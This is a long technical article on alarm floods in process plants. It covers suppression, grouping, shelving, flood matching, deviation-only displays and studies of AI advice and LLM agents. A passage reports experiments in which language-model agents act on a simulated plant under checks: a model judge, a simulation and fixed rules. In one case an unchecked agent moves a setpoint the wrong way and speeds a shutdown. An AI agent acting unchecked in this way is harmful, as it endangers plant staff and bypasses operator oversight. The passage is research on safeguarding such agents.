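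Ten is therefore a sensible warning level, but people don't suddenly fail when an eleventh alarm arrives. The professionals in the experiment could handle more than ten, but they had little else to do. In a real upset they would also be adjusting the process and talking to the outside crew. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, considers ten in ten minutes possible only for short periods and with simple alarms. The drum's high-level alarm takes ten minutes to diagnose and act on, so it would fill the whole period by itself. EEMUA warns that more than 100 alarms in ten minutes will very likely make operators stop using the alarm system. Milford Haven and Toledo both exceeded that rate.

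### Why good alarms still arrive together

A rationalization team asks whether each alarm would be useful on its own, but a single failure can set off many alarms. Slaugenhaupt's *Should there be fewer alarms, more alarms, or just the right number?* gives the example of a compressor that supplies air to valves and other devices. If it fails, every device reports a loss of air, and the systems that use those devices then raise alarms of their own. All of these alarms are true, but most add no information once the operator knows the compressor has failed.

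Reising and Montgomery surveyed 37 operator consoles, mainly in North America. About a third met EEMUA's target for normal operation, but only two came close to its target for upsets, and those two may not have had a serious upset during the survey. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. One site had been rationalizing its alarms for ten years and had recently cut its average alarm rate by about 75%, yet still had high rates after major upsets.

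### Forty alarms from one compressor

Suppose the oil pressure in a gas compressor falls and a safety trip stops the machine. Gas backs up in the vessels upstream, while furnaces downstream run short of fuel. Over the next ten minutes, the operator receives 40 alarms:

- one for low oil pressure and one for the compressor trip
- 14 from the stopped compressor, such as low speed, low flow and low discharge pressure
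- 12 from six pressures upstream, each of which passes a "high" and then a "high-high" limit
- eight from furnace burners with low fuel pressure
- four from a faulty gas analyser elsewhere in the plant, which keeps repeating the same alarm

The table shows what happens as engineers add one method after another, on a system that gives every new alarm its own line.

| Method added | Alarms that sound | Lines left on the list |
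|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| State-based suppression for the stopped compressor | 26 | 26 |
| Hiding "high" once "high-high" is active | 26 | 20 |
| One group alarm for the eight burners | 19 | 13 |
| Marking the first alarm | 19 | 13 |
| Shelving the analyser's alarm after it sounds twice | 17 | 9 |

An operator can read nine lines, but 17 alarms in ten minutes still make a flood.

State-based suppression removes the most alarms here and requires no action from the operator. Once the system registers the compressor as stopped, it hides the alarms that result only from the stop. But the system can register the wrong state. If it relies on a single switch that sticks in the "stopped" position, it will keep hiding the compressor's low-flow and low-pressure alarms after the operators restart it, and nobody will know to lift the suppression. Contradictory readings are the sign of this failure,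 such as the motor drawing current while the compressor is registered as stopped.

Designers can make the system check for such contradictions, raise an alarm when it finds one and show the hidden alarms until someone resolves it. Showing too many alarms is usually safer than hiding too many. Slaugenhaupt warns that suppressing alarms during upsets requires the right sensors, as a safety system does, and can be even more complex than a safety system because it may affect hundreds of alarms. The Toledo refinery's new alarm policy, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, allows suppression after a trip only where hiding the alarm can't create a hazard.

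Hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm sounds loses little information, because a pressure above the upper limit is also above the lower one. This shortens the alarm list but doesn't slow the flood, since the "high" alarm has normally sounded already. If the pressure drops back between the two limits, the "high" alarm should reappear, because otherwise the operator will see a clear list while the pressure is still too high. The system should also log both alarms, because the interval between them shows how fast the pressure rose.

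Grouping replaces the eight burner alarms with a single message that fuel pressure is low at several burners. This points to a shared cause but can hide a separate fault. If one burner also has a blocked fuel line, its alarm will look like the other seven, and the operator may discover the blockage only when the fuel supply recovers and the group alarm doesn't clear. Operators should therefore be able to open the group and see which burners are in it, and the alarm should sound again when another burner is added.

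Grouping alarms can fail when a fault is new. Engineers can only group alarms for consequences they foresee, and few would have linked the Toledo crude tower's alarms with those from the fuel gas system. When a fault spreads by an unexpected route, its alarms may belong to no group or to several that seem unrelated, so the list still fills up. Operators who see this should suspect that the plant is doing something its designers didn't plan for. Software that compares a flood with past ones can also fail when the fault is new.

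Marking the first alarm doesn't shorten the list, but it shows the operator that low oil pressure came before the trip, so someone should check the oil system before restarting the compressor. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, many nuclear operators said that the order of alarms helped them understand how a disturbance began and developed. But the first alarm doesn't always indicate the first event. If the oil-pressure alarm has a ten-second on-delay and the trip alarm has none, the system may mark the trip as first. A trend graph would show that the oil pressure fell first. The system can avoid this mistake by ordering alarms by when each measurement crossed its limit, rather than when the alarm sounded.

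Shelving lets the operator deal with a nuisance that no engineer predicted, such as the faulty analyser. But a shelved alarm stays silent even if the condition becomes real or gets worse. At Toledo, operators could shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours, so an alarm shelved in the first minutes of a flood could still be silent on the next shift. Shelving should expire much sooner during an upset, and some alarms should not be shelvable at all. The list of shelved alarms should show current readings, because a level that is still climbing is a sign that someone has shelved the wrong alarm.

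### Hiding alarms or rearranging them

Suppression takes an alarm off the operator's main list. Designers can instead keep every alarm visible and either sort the list or move the less important alarms to a separate screen. A design mistake then hides nothing, but operators have more to look through.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared two ways of handling nuisance and redundant alarms in a full-scale simulator in Norway. The researchers either hid these alarms on a list that operators could call up or displayed them on a separate low-priority screen. Six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about 50%, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about 75%.

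All the crews coped with the disturbances, and the design of the alarm system had little effect on their performance. The operators preferred the greatest reduction in alarms, and preferred hiding alarms to moving them to the low-priority screen. They found little useful information on that screen and worried that it might distract them or that someone might read the wrong list. But they didn't want the system to discard the alarms, because they used them to confirm what had happened. They found nothing important missing in any scenario, which is encouraging, but a study of six crews can't show how often the same rules would hide something vital during an unforeseen fault.

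The experiments that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed had mixed results. In one, with seven two-person crews, a filter removed about half the alarms but made little difference to performance. Crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and the filter didn't prevent this drop. In another, nine three-person crews used a system that coloured alarms by their current importance. They identified the initial fault no faster than with an ordinary system, but noticed a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios.

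A third experiment hid the alarms that typically follow a reactor or turbine trip. Operators then missed half as many of the unusual alarms. One operator objected that the timing of the usual alarms helps a crew understand what is happening, which is a good reason to keep hidden alarms in the record with their times.

Sorting by priority helped less consistently. In the student experiment, it improved performance by about 40% at 20 alarms per ten minutes, according to Automation World. Buddaraju found no significant advantage among the professionals, although their average times were slightly better with sorting. Only about 5% of their alarms were high priority, so there were fewer urgent alarms to bring to the top.

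Drastically reducing alarms may not help operators find the fault. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a test in which 11 operators from an ethylene plant handled a simulated compressor trip. While shutting down the affected equipment, they had to discover that a valve shown as closed on the display was open. State-based alarms reduced the number of alarms from about 250 to about five, and operators reported a lower workload. But the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before they found the valve.

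Automating the shutdown worked better: it reduced the operator's control actions from about 120 to eight, and both workload and gas losses fell. In *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) also credit automation with improving performance and workload, and state-based alarms specifically with lowering workload. An operator who doesn't have to close dozens of valves has more time to check that they closed.

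A reasonable policy is to suppress an alarm only when engineers can show that it means nothing in a clearly defined state, such as a low-flow alarm when the compressor is stopped. If an alarm's meaning depends on the fault, they should move it down the list instead. Operators should be able to see every hidden alarm with a single command.

### Alarm summaries for a flood

An ordinary alarm list shows the newest alarm at the top. In a flood, new lines push older ones down while the operator is reading them, and soon off the page. The operator may miss an alarm that clears on a later page. When there were many alarms, the nuclear operators stopped using such lists and turned to panels where each alarm had a fixed position. They found the list more useful later in a disturbance, when they wanted details and the order of events.

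Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial of alternative alarm lists with 45 operators from four Sasol plants in South Africa. Each operator worked through six simulated floods, which lasted eight to ten minutes and averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes. About 30 different alarms produced that total, so deadbands and delays might have removed many of the repeats. The operators had to identify where the trouble was, which alarms were most important and what was wrong.

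The trial compared a conventional display with two that had a new kind of overview above the detailed list. One overview grouped alarms by equipment. The other showed each plant area's alarms in a row, arranged chronologically with the newest on the right. This made it easier to see that several alarms in one area had started together, while another area's problems were older.

The researchers also taught a strategy for using the displays. The operator chooses an area from the overview, limits the detailed list to that area and looks for a pattern among its alarms. After recording the response, the operator acknowledges the area's alarms together and moves to the next area. Operators who used this strategy more effectively scored better, and the benefit was greater with the time-based overview than with the conventional display.

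Many operators reverted to reading one long list, as they did at work, which made the three displays almost equivalent. Nobody had shown them their scores during training. Some thought they were doing better with their old method because they noticed fewer alarms and didn't realize how many they were missing.

*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) compares the time-based display with the conventional list, using 24 certified operators. When operators used the time-based display and focused it on one equipment area at a time, they responded to more process events and made fewer false responses than with the conventional list. Because the display and the strategy were tested together, the comparison doesn't show how much either would help by itself.

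Sasol also installed the time-based display in a working control room for three months. All the operators at one console chose to use it, as did half of those at another, and they asked to keep it afterwards. This shows that operators found it practical, but the simulated floods are better evidence that it helps them understand an upset. In those simulations, though, operators only had to interpret alarms, without controlling the plant at the same time.

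### What to do once a flood has begun

During a flood, an operator should first check the few pressures, levels and temperatures that could soon cause harm, rather than try to answer every alarm in order. After the compressor trip, these would include the six rising pressures upstream. Reducing the feed may give the operator more time, even before anyone knows why the compressor stopped.

The operator can then work through the plant area by area. If a vessel is filling, they should compare its inflow with its outflow. If two people share the console, one should control the process while the other looks for the cause. Operators should also keep checking for a second fault, because people can stop looking once they have an explanation that fits the first few alarms.

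At some point during an alarm flood, operators have to stop diagnosing and make the plant safe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the Toledo refinery had no guidance on which conditions should lead operators to shut down the crude tower or circulate its oil without fresh feed. It concluded that either step would probably have helped them cope with the alarms and identify the actions that mattered.

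Sites should write down these conditions in advance, with limits based on how quickly each hazard develops. For the compressor, a procedure might require operators to cut off the feed if any of the following happens:

- an upstream pressure exceeds its safe limit and doesn't fall within two minutes
- nobody can explain a rising level within ten minutes
- the relief system or another safeguard becomes unavailable

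These limits should apply even if someone has a plausible harmless explanation, as the staff did at Marshall.

A high alarm rate alone is a poor reason to shut down, since a few faulty instruments can produce a flood of alarms while the plant is stable. But it should prompt the crew to ask whether they still understand what the plant is doing. If they don't, spending longer at the console may only let the problem spread.

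Shutting down also has risks. Chemical Processing notes in its account of the ethylene trial that sudden changes in pressure and temperature make leaks more likely. Stopping one unit can also upset others. Where possible, a plant should therefore have a safe intermediate state, such as circulating oil without fresh feed, and automation to help operators reach it.

Operators also need to know that managers expect them to stop an unsafe process, and don't just give them permission to. They should practise that decision on a simulator, which the Toledo refinery did not have for its crude tower. Afterwards, an instructor should show them which alarms they missed and when they could still have stopped the process safely.

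## Software and AI that help operators during an upset

Hiding and rearranging alarms still leaves the operator to diagnose the problem. Software can also compare an alarm flood with earlier ones, suggest a response or carry one out. Operators need this help most when they are overloaded, but that is also when they have the least time to check it.

### Recognizing a flood from past ones

If a compressor trips twice for the same reason, it will set off roughly the same alarms both times. A program that recognizes the pattern can show the operator what caused the earlier alarm flood and how the crew dealt with it. But the two alarm sequences will rarely match exactly, because nuisance alarms appear among the others and alarms that sound at nearly the same time can switch order.

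Biologists use the Smith-Waterman algorithm to find the stretches of two DNA sequences that match best, even when the sequences have gained or lost a few letters. In 2013, Cheng, Izadi and Chen adapted it to compare alarm floods, taking into account when each alarm sounded.

Suppose a past flood had four alarms, in this order: low oil pressure, compressor trip, low discharge pressure and high upstream pressure. The new flood starts with the same first two alarms. A faulty gas analyser then raises an alarm, followed by high upstream pressure and, one second later, low discharge pressure. All the other alarms are at least ten seconds apart.

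The ordinary algorithm gives 2 points for pairing identical alarms, and takes off 1 point for pairing different alarms or for skipping one. It fills in a table with one row for each old alarm and one column for each new one. Each cell holds the largest of four numbers:

- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus the points for pairing this row's alarm with this column's
- the cell above, minus 1
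- the cell to the left, minus 1
- zero, which lets a match begin anywhere in the flood

Cells outside the table count as zero.

| Past flood (down), new flood (across) | Oil | Trip | Analyser | Upstream | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Discharge | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Upstream | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The best score is 5. Pairing the oil, trip and upstream alarms correctly earns 6 points, and pairing the old discharge alarm with the analyser alarm loses one. The new discharge alarm comes one place too late to count.

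A difference of one second is weak evidence about the cause, so the program should give partial credit for it. In a simplified version, the program looks for the old alarm anywhere in the new flood, *d* seconds from the alarm it is comparing, and gives the pair −1 + 3*e*^(−*d*²/8) points. An identical alarm (*d* = 0) still scores 2 points, one that sounded a second away scores about 1.65, and one ten seconds away scores about −1.

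The best match now skips the analyser alarm and pairs the last two alarms even though their order differs, which scores 2 + 2 − 1 + 1.65 + 1.65 = 6.3 points. The past flood would score 8 against itself, so the similarity has risen from 63% to 6.3 / 8 = 79%.

During an upset, the program has only the first alarms of the flood to work with. After the oil and trip alarms, the new flood matches the old one perfectly, but it also matches every other flood that began with those two alarms. Waiting for more alarms would narrow down the candidates, but it would use up time the operator needs.

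The calculation always produces a best match, even for a fault the plant has never had. Engineers therefore have to set a minimum score, below which the program reports that it found nothing similar. A new fault that begins like an old one can still score above this minimum and lead the operator to investigate the wrong cause. Engineers can find out how often this happens by removing every example of one fault from the library, replaying its alarms and counting the false matches.

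Correctly matching an upset to a past incident can also mislead operators if the recorded explanation of that incident is wrong. At Toledo, a program that matched the 2022 flood with the 2019 near miss might have sent the operators to look for the blockage that investigators had blamed, instead of the valve the operators had opened.

### AI advice in the Torino experiments

Software can also recommend what to do next. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the Politecnico di Torino in which 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Most were master's students in chemical engineering with 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant.

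The researchers divided them into four equal groups:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen, with AI suggestions |

The AI system detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and suggested a shortened list of steps. People who had the system could follow its suggestions, the full procedures or both.

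Everyone dealt with three faults in the same order. The first two affected the pressure in a methanol tank and caused few alarms. The third was a cooling failure that set off an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor. The participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes.

Afterwards, participants rated the support they had received. During the flood, people with white alarms gave the display 2.2 out of 5 for helping them tell priorities apart, while people with coloured alarms and paper procedures gave it 4.1. The low rating is unsurprising because the white display showed no priorities. Ratings of the procedures in the flood ranged from 3.1 in the AI group to 3.6 in the group with white alarms. These differences were not statistically significant, so the ratings show no clear effect of the AI.

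*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed simulator records from 87 of the participants. In both of the quieter scenarios, people with AI suggestions reacted sooner, restored the tank pressure faster and had fewer alarms than people who had only the on-screen procedures. Their error rate was not significantly lower, though almost everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario anyway.

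During the flood, the AI group's only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms, which does not cool the reactor. One reason the AI didn't help more may be that only someone out in the plant could repair the cooling system. The console operator had to hold the temperature down in the meantime, so an early diagnosis was less useful.

Colouring alarms by priority seemed to help in the flood. Fewer people let the reactor overheat in the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures than in the group with white alarms, although both groups had about the same number of alarms. But this evidence is not strong, because Amazu and colleagues made nearly 100 statistical comparisons, and about five would look significant even if the support had no effect. The AI's effect on speed was much clearer.

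Two statistical models rank the groups differently for success in the flood. A Bayesian network put the chance of success at 22% with white alarms, 52% with coloured alarms and paper, 36% with on-screen procedures and 31% with AI. A logistic regression gave 31%, 38%, 43% and 45% for the same groups in the same order. The regression appears to number the groups one to four and fit a single trend, so it could hardly have shown a peak at the second group. Neither ranking is reliable, because direct comparisons found no significant difference in errors between paper and screen, or between screen and AI.

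The flood also came last for everyone, so tiredness may have affected the results. Working operators might use the advice differently from students who had learned the plant that day.

### Agents that choose the response themselves

AI agents can propose a response and carry it out without an operator. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes a fix and a simulation tests it. If the fix fails, the model gets the result and tries again. After a set number of failures, the system falls back on a shutdown or a person. On a simulated mixing unit, the agents dealt with a clogged pipe after a few attempts.

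Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested agents on a larger simulated plant that makes acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has 22 alarms, eight control loops and 11 automatic safety functions that agents cannot override. An agent can change setpoints or the feed rate, start a spare pump, or operate equipment such as the emergency cooling. Each scenario involved one to three faults. Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

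In one arrangement, the plant carried out any valid command. In the others, a command had to pass one of four checks:

- a second call to the same language model, which judged the proposal
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes, which compared the proposal with doing nothing
- fixed rules, which checked that the agent had cited real readings, identified the hazard, had the authority to act and followed the procedure
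- the same fixed rules combined with a 30-minute simulation

The number of plant stops in the 20 scenarios was as follows:

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, unchecked agents reduced the stops from 18 to seven, and checked agents reduced them to between five and eight. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an agent, checked or not. Often the agent only had to start the spare when a pump failed.

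The kind of check mattered most for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Without a check, it took no action in any of the four scenarios in which a single pump failed. With the fixed rules, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes in all four. The rules required the model to fill in a structured record, and each rejection listed what was missing. This may have helped the model produce a usable command. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test the rules separately from the record and the feedback, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

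The language-model judge was the same small model as the agent, so it was likely to make the same mistakes. If it rejected every proposal, the plant received no new command, which usually led to a stop in this plant. Blocking good actions can therefore do as much harm as approving bad ones.

Checks also affected how often the plant stopped in a separate set of runs, where GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped nine times without a check, 11 times with the judge, five times with the simulation and five times with the fixed rules. When a drum in the distillation section leaked, the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew off even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

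If an agent moves a setpoint the wrong way, a simulation can expose the mistake by showing the drum emptying. Fixed rules may miss it, because the agent can have permission to change the setpoint and cite the right readings. But in these tests the simulation was an exact copy of the plant, including its current faults. A model of a real plant would have errors, and they might be largest during an unusual fault.

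In four scenarios, all with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If no combination works, the agent should recognize that it can't keep the plant within its limits, and call a person or begin a controlled shutdown while there is still time. An agent scored by counting plant stops gets no credit for doing this well.

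The agents had a good starting point for diagnosis. A simple program ranked a real fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a real fault in their top three in every scenario. Operators might get more from a short list, with a way to tell the candidates apart, than from a single answer. But every fault was in the catalogue that the programs chose from, so these results don't show how well they would diagnose a fault outside it.

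The simulated plant was also paused while the agents worked. With the simulation check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds to reach a decision on the researchers' hardware. The fastest single-pump failure stops the plant after about 414 seconds, so in real time the decision would have come about nine seconds before the plant stopped, even if the system had detected the fault immediately. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds.

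Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are also small and far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. More capable models might choose better actions, but they would still need accurate information about the plant and enough time to use it.

### Detecting trouble on a real plant

Software can't advise on a fault until something has detected it. Anomaly detectors learn what normal readings look like and flag readings that differ. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium.

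Each detector was allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of normal readings. At one reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, that allows about three false alarms a day. Fixing this rate in advance keeps a detector from looking better only because it raises more alarms.

Blakely imitated cyberattacks by applying the same seven kinds of disturbance to recorded data from both processes. For each kind, the table shows the share of altered readings that the best classical detector and the best neural network detector flagged. Classical detectors use older statistical methods.

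| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Degraded sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Coupled readings shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Small, plausible setpoint changes | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
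| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best classical detectors detected only one fewer disturbance in the plant than in the simulator, while the neural detectors missed nearly all the disturbances they had detected in the simulator. A detector that flags 10% of readings might still detect a disturbance that lasts for hours, but would be of little use for a short one.

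The two processes are very different, so we can't attribute the drop to the simulator alone. The tests also used artificial attacks rather than equipment faults. The real facility ran steadily for nearly the whole record, with no startups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better when a process keeps changing, but we can't test that with these data.

Whether a detector catches a faulty sensor depends on what it measures. A detector based on how fast readings change rated a sensor frozen at a wrong value as less abnormal than a healthy one, because healthy readings always fluctuate a little. Detectors that compared the value with its normal level found the frozen sensor easily. A site should therefore use more than one kind of detector, and first run them on its own data without alerting operators, to see how many alarms they would add.

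### What control rooms have now

Operators of other large systems had little AI help in 2025. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff from European power grids, railways and air traffic control, reports that grid engineers depend heavily on simulation and have limited access to automated assistants. The engineers work out a solution by hand, then simulate it before they act. Air traffic supervisors have no integrated tool to advise them on when to split or merge sections of airspace. Railways are exploring several arrangements, from assistants that suggest new train schedules to systems that reschedule trains by themselves.

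Process plants seem to be in a similar position. Amazu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that plants hardly used AI recommendation systems, and Gill and colleagues described fault handling in 2025 as still mostly manual. Based on the grid engineers' routine, a modest first use for AI might be to search for possible responses, while the engineers keep testing them in a simulation they already trust.

The software also has to leave the operator time to respond. Mussi and colleagues use "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can still work. If the drum will trip in 15 minutes and a valve takes two minutes to stop the inflow, that moment comes after 13 minutes. If the operator needs five minutes to judge a suggestion, the software has eight minutes to produce one. If none has arrived by then, the operator should stop waiting and cut the inflow.

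## Displays that show only what has departed from normal

Operators have more time to respond if they notice a problem before it sets off an alarm. Early signs are hard to spot on a conventional process screen, where dozens of readings appear in equally bright colours whether or not anything is wrong. A deviation-only display stays dark or grey while readings are normal and highlights only those that are not. This makes problems easier to see, but the display can look the same when monitoring has stopped as it does when the plant is healthy.

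### Dark panels, grey screens and overviews

The old wall panels of alarm windows worked this way, since every window was dark when all was well. The "dark cockpit" in aircraft follows the same idea. In normal flight most of the lights on the system switches are off, so a lit one indicates a fault or an unusual setting. An exception list does the same in text, and might include only controllers left in manual, pumps out of service and alarms shelved by operators.

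On process screens, designers usually keep the diagram and remove most of the colour. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules of this kind for Fermilab's particle accelerators. Under its "dull screen" approach, normal equipment appears in grey, and each bright colour has only one meaning. Red marks a critical alarm, orange a less urgent one and magenta a reading known to be bad. Live values stay visible in green and setpoints in blue. Because about 8% of men are colour-blind, Hill and colleagues also want designers to test the most important items for legibility. Adding a shape or label to the colour is a simple safeguard.

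An overview display can show how far each value is from normal on a common scale:

*deviation = (reading − target) / (alarm limit − target)*

Each deviation is a fraction of the distance from the target to the alarm limit, so it is 0 at the target and 1 at the limit. If the drum's level is 62%, with a target of 50% and a high alarm at 80%, the deviation is 12/30, or 0.4. If the pump's pressure is 5.1 bar, with a target of 6 and a low alarm at 4.5, the deviation is 0.6. The pressure is closer to its limit, which an operator would struggle to see by comparing "62%" with "5.1 bar". Each value also needs an arrow or a short graph beside it, because the scale doesn't show how fast the value is changing. A level climbing by five points a minute would reach its alarm in under four minutes, while the pressure might stay where it is for weeks.

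Designers have not settled on one form of overview. Vargas describes three prototypes from different design teams: Calm Water, Heat Map and Visual Thesaurus.

### One screen drawn twice

Suppose the drum's outlet filter is clogging again, and the controller has so far masked the problem by opening the outlet valve from its usual 40% to 75%. The table describes two screens an operator might see.

| Item | Conventional screen | Deviation-only screen |
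|---|---|---|
| Background | Black | Light grey |
| Drum | Shaded steel vessel with bright blue liquid, "50.0%" | Grey outline, with a grey pointer inside a band from 45% to 55% |
| Pump | Bright green, "RUNNING" | Grey symbol |
| Pipes | A different colour for each liquid | Thin grey lines |
| Outlet valve | Bright green, "75.0%" | Orange pointer far above its band, with a graph that has risen for three hours |

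On the conventional screen, only one number differs from its usual value. To notice the difference, the operator has to remember that the valve is usually at 40% when this much liquid is flowing.

The deviation-only screen works because an engineer has defined a normal range of valve positions for each flow, say 35% to 45% at the current flow. Without that range, the screen would show "75.0%" in grey, and the operator would be no better off. A company that only recolours its old screens will therefore miss much of the benefit.

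### Deciding what is normal and what stays visible

What counts as normal depends on what the plant is doing. The drum's pump should be running while the drum is in use and off during standby, when almost any level may be acceptable. During a startup the level rises from zero, so the normal range has to rise with it.

As with state-based suppression, registering the wrong state can hide a real fault. For example, a stopped pump looks normal on a screen that is using the standby settings. The operator can catch the mistake if the screen always displays the state in use. Engineers also have to revise the bands whenever they change the equipment. At Toledo, nobody told the operators that a new instrument had changed the meaning of the water level, and a grey screen with outdated bands could have misled them just as much.

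Some information should always be visible. Hill and colleagues want critical alarms to appear on every relevant page, and alarm and interlock status to stay in fixed positions. The feed rate, the main trends and any disabled safety function should also always be shown, because operators need them to interpret whatever turns orange.

Operators then need a quick route from the overview to the details. Fermilab's guide describes two levels of display, with large "comfort displays" that show the whole crew the condition of the accelerators and workstation screens that support particular tasks. If a single indicator shows that all the conditions for starting a machine are "met", operators must be able to open it and see each condition, and moving down one level should take one click. Text read from ten feet away has to be about 39-point, compared with 9-point at a desk, so a wall display has room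 for far fewer numbers.

### Tests with operators

The best-known test of such designs took place in 2004 at a site with two nearly identical ethylene plants. The older plant had conventional displays. NOVA Chemicals had built the newer one with displays based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of companies and universities led by Honeywell, which sells control systems. *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006), written by a consultant involved in the study, reports that 10 operators from the older plant and 11 from the newer one handled matching upsets, each group on its own plant's simulator.

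Operators with the new displays took 10.6 minutes on average to deal with an upset, compared with 18.1 minutes for the others. The ASM Consortium's *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007) gives the other results for each of the four scenarios:

| Scenario | Noticed before an alarm, old displays | Noticed before an alarm, new displays | Resolved, old displays | Resolved, new displays |
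|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 82% | 70% | 100% |
| 7 | 10% | 82% | 80% | 91% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 81% |
| Average | 10% | 48% | 70% | 93% |

Both accounts give the last average as 96%, but the four figures above it average 93%. The new displays didn't always help operators detect problems early. In scenario 8, two of the 10 operators with the old displays noticed the problem before an alarm, and none of the 11 with the new displays did.

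The overall difference is large, but the displays may not account for all of it. Operators stayed with the plant they knew, so the study also compared two workforces. The two groups had similar experience, and the older plant's operators were qualified in slightly more areas. But staff at the newer plant had trained extensively on simulators before it started up, and the plant had adopted other practices that the ASM Consortium recommended. However, the old displays already followed many of the Consortium's guidelines, so the new ones might have a bigger advantage over the screens at a typical plant.

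Colour was also only one of many changes. Honeywell's *Improved Operations Through Advanced Operator Interfaces* (2005) lists colour-coding "only for critical information" alongside built-in trends and quick access to documents. The new screens showed several levels of detail at once, and selecting something on one level brought up the matching details on another. Graphs of the most important variables were always on screen. The test therefore supports a well-organized display that includes plenty of information about normal running, but it doesn't show that hiding normal values would help.

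The industry still relies heavily on this study. A table in the refining magazine PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) repeats its figures, including the 96%, as evidence for advanced displays. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, tried similar graphics on a power station simulator and reported very positive comments from operators. EPRI also noted that people grow satisfied with whatever screens they have, regardless of merit. Operators' approval of a new screen is therefore weak evidence that they will handle an upset better with it.

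### Showing the physics of the process

Ecological interface design takes a different approach. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, who developed it, wanted displays to show the physical constraints on a process, so that operators could reason about faults nobody had foreseen. For the drum, the main constraint is the mass balance:

*inflow − outflow = rate at which the volume of liquid in the drum rises*

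An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the drum and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. If the line slopes, the drum should be filling or emptying.

Suppose both meters read 20 cubic metres a minute, but the level is rising by one percentage point, or 4 cubic metres, a minute. Either at least one reading is wrong or liquid is flowing through an unmeasured route. The operator can see this contradiction even if all three readings are within their normal bands and no engineer has written an alarm for it. The operators at Milford Haven lacked this kind of help because they had no overview of flows in and out.

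Vicente's laboratory studies used a small simulated water system with two tanks. People generally diagnosed faults better when the display showed these constraints. Greg Jamieson later tested an ecological display with professional operators on a full-scale petrochemical simulator, and many of the results agreed with the laboratory findings, which makes the approach more credible for real plants. But an ecological display keeps the relationships on the screen during normal operation, so these studies don't support a blank screen either.

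### When a quiet screen is wrong

The main objection to deviation-only displays is that a blank display can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the monitoring has failed. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts their last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, new readings piled up behind it, and the system had no way of alerting the operators to the failure.

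At 14:41 the computer running the alarm software failed. The software, still stalled, moved to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both computers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main computer. Its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they thought they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen.

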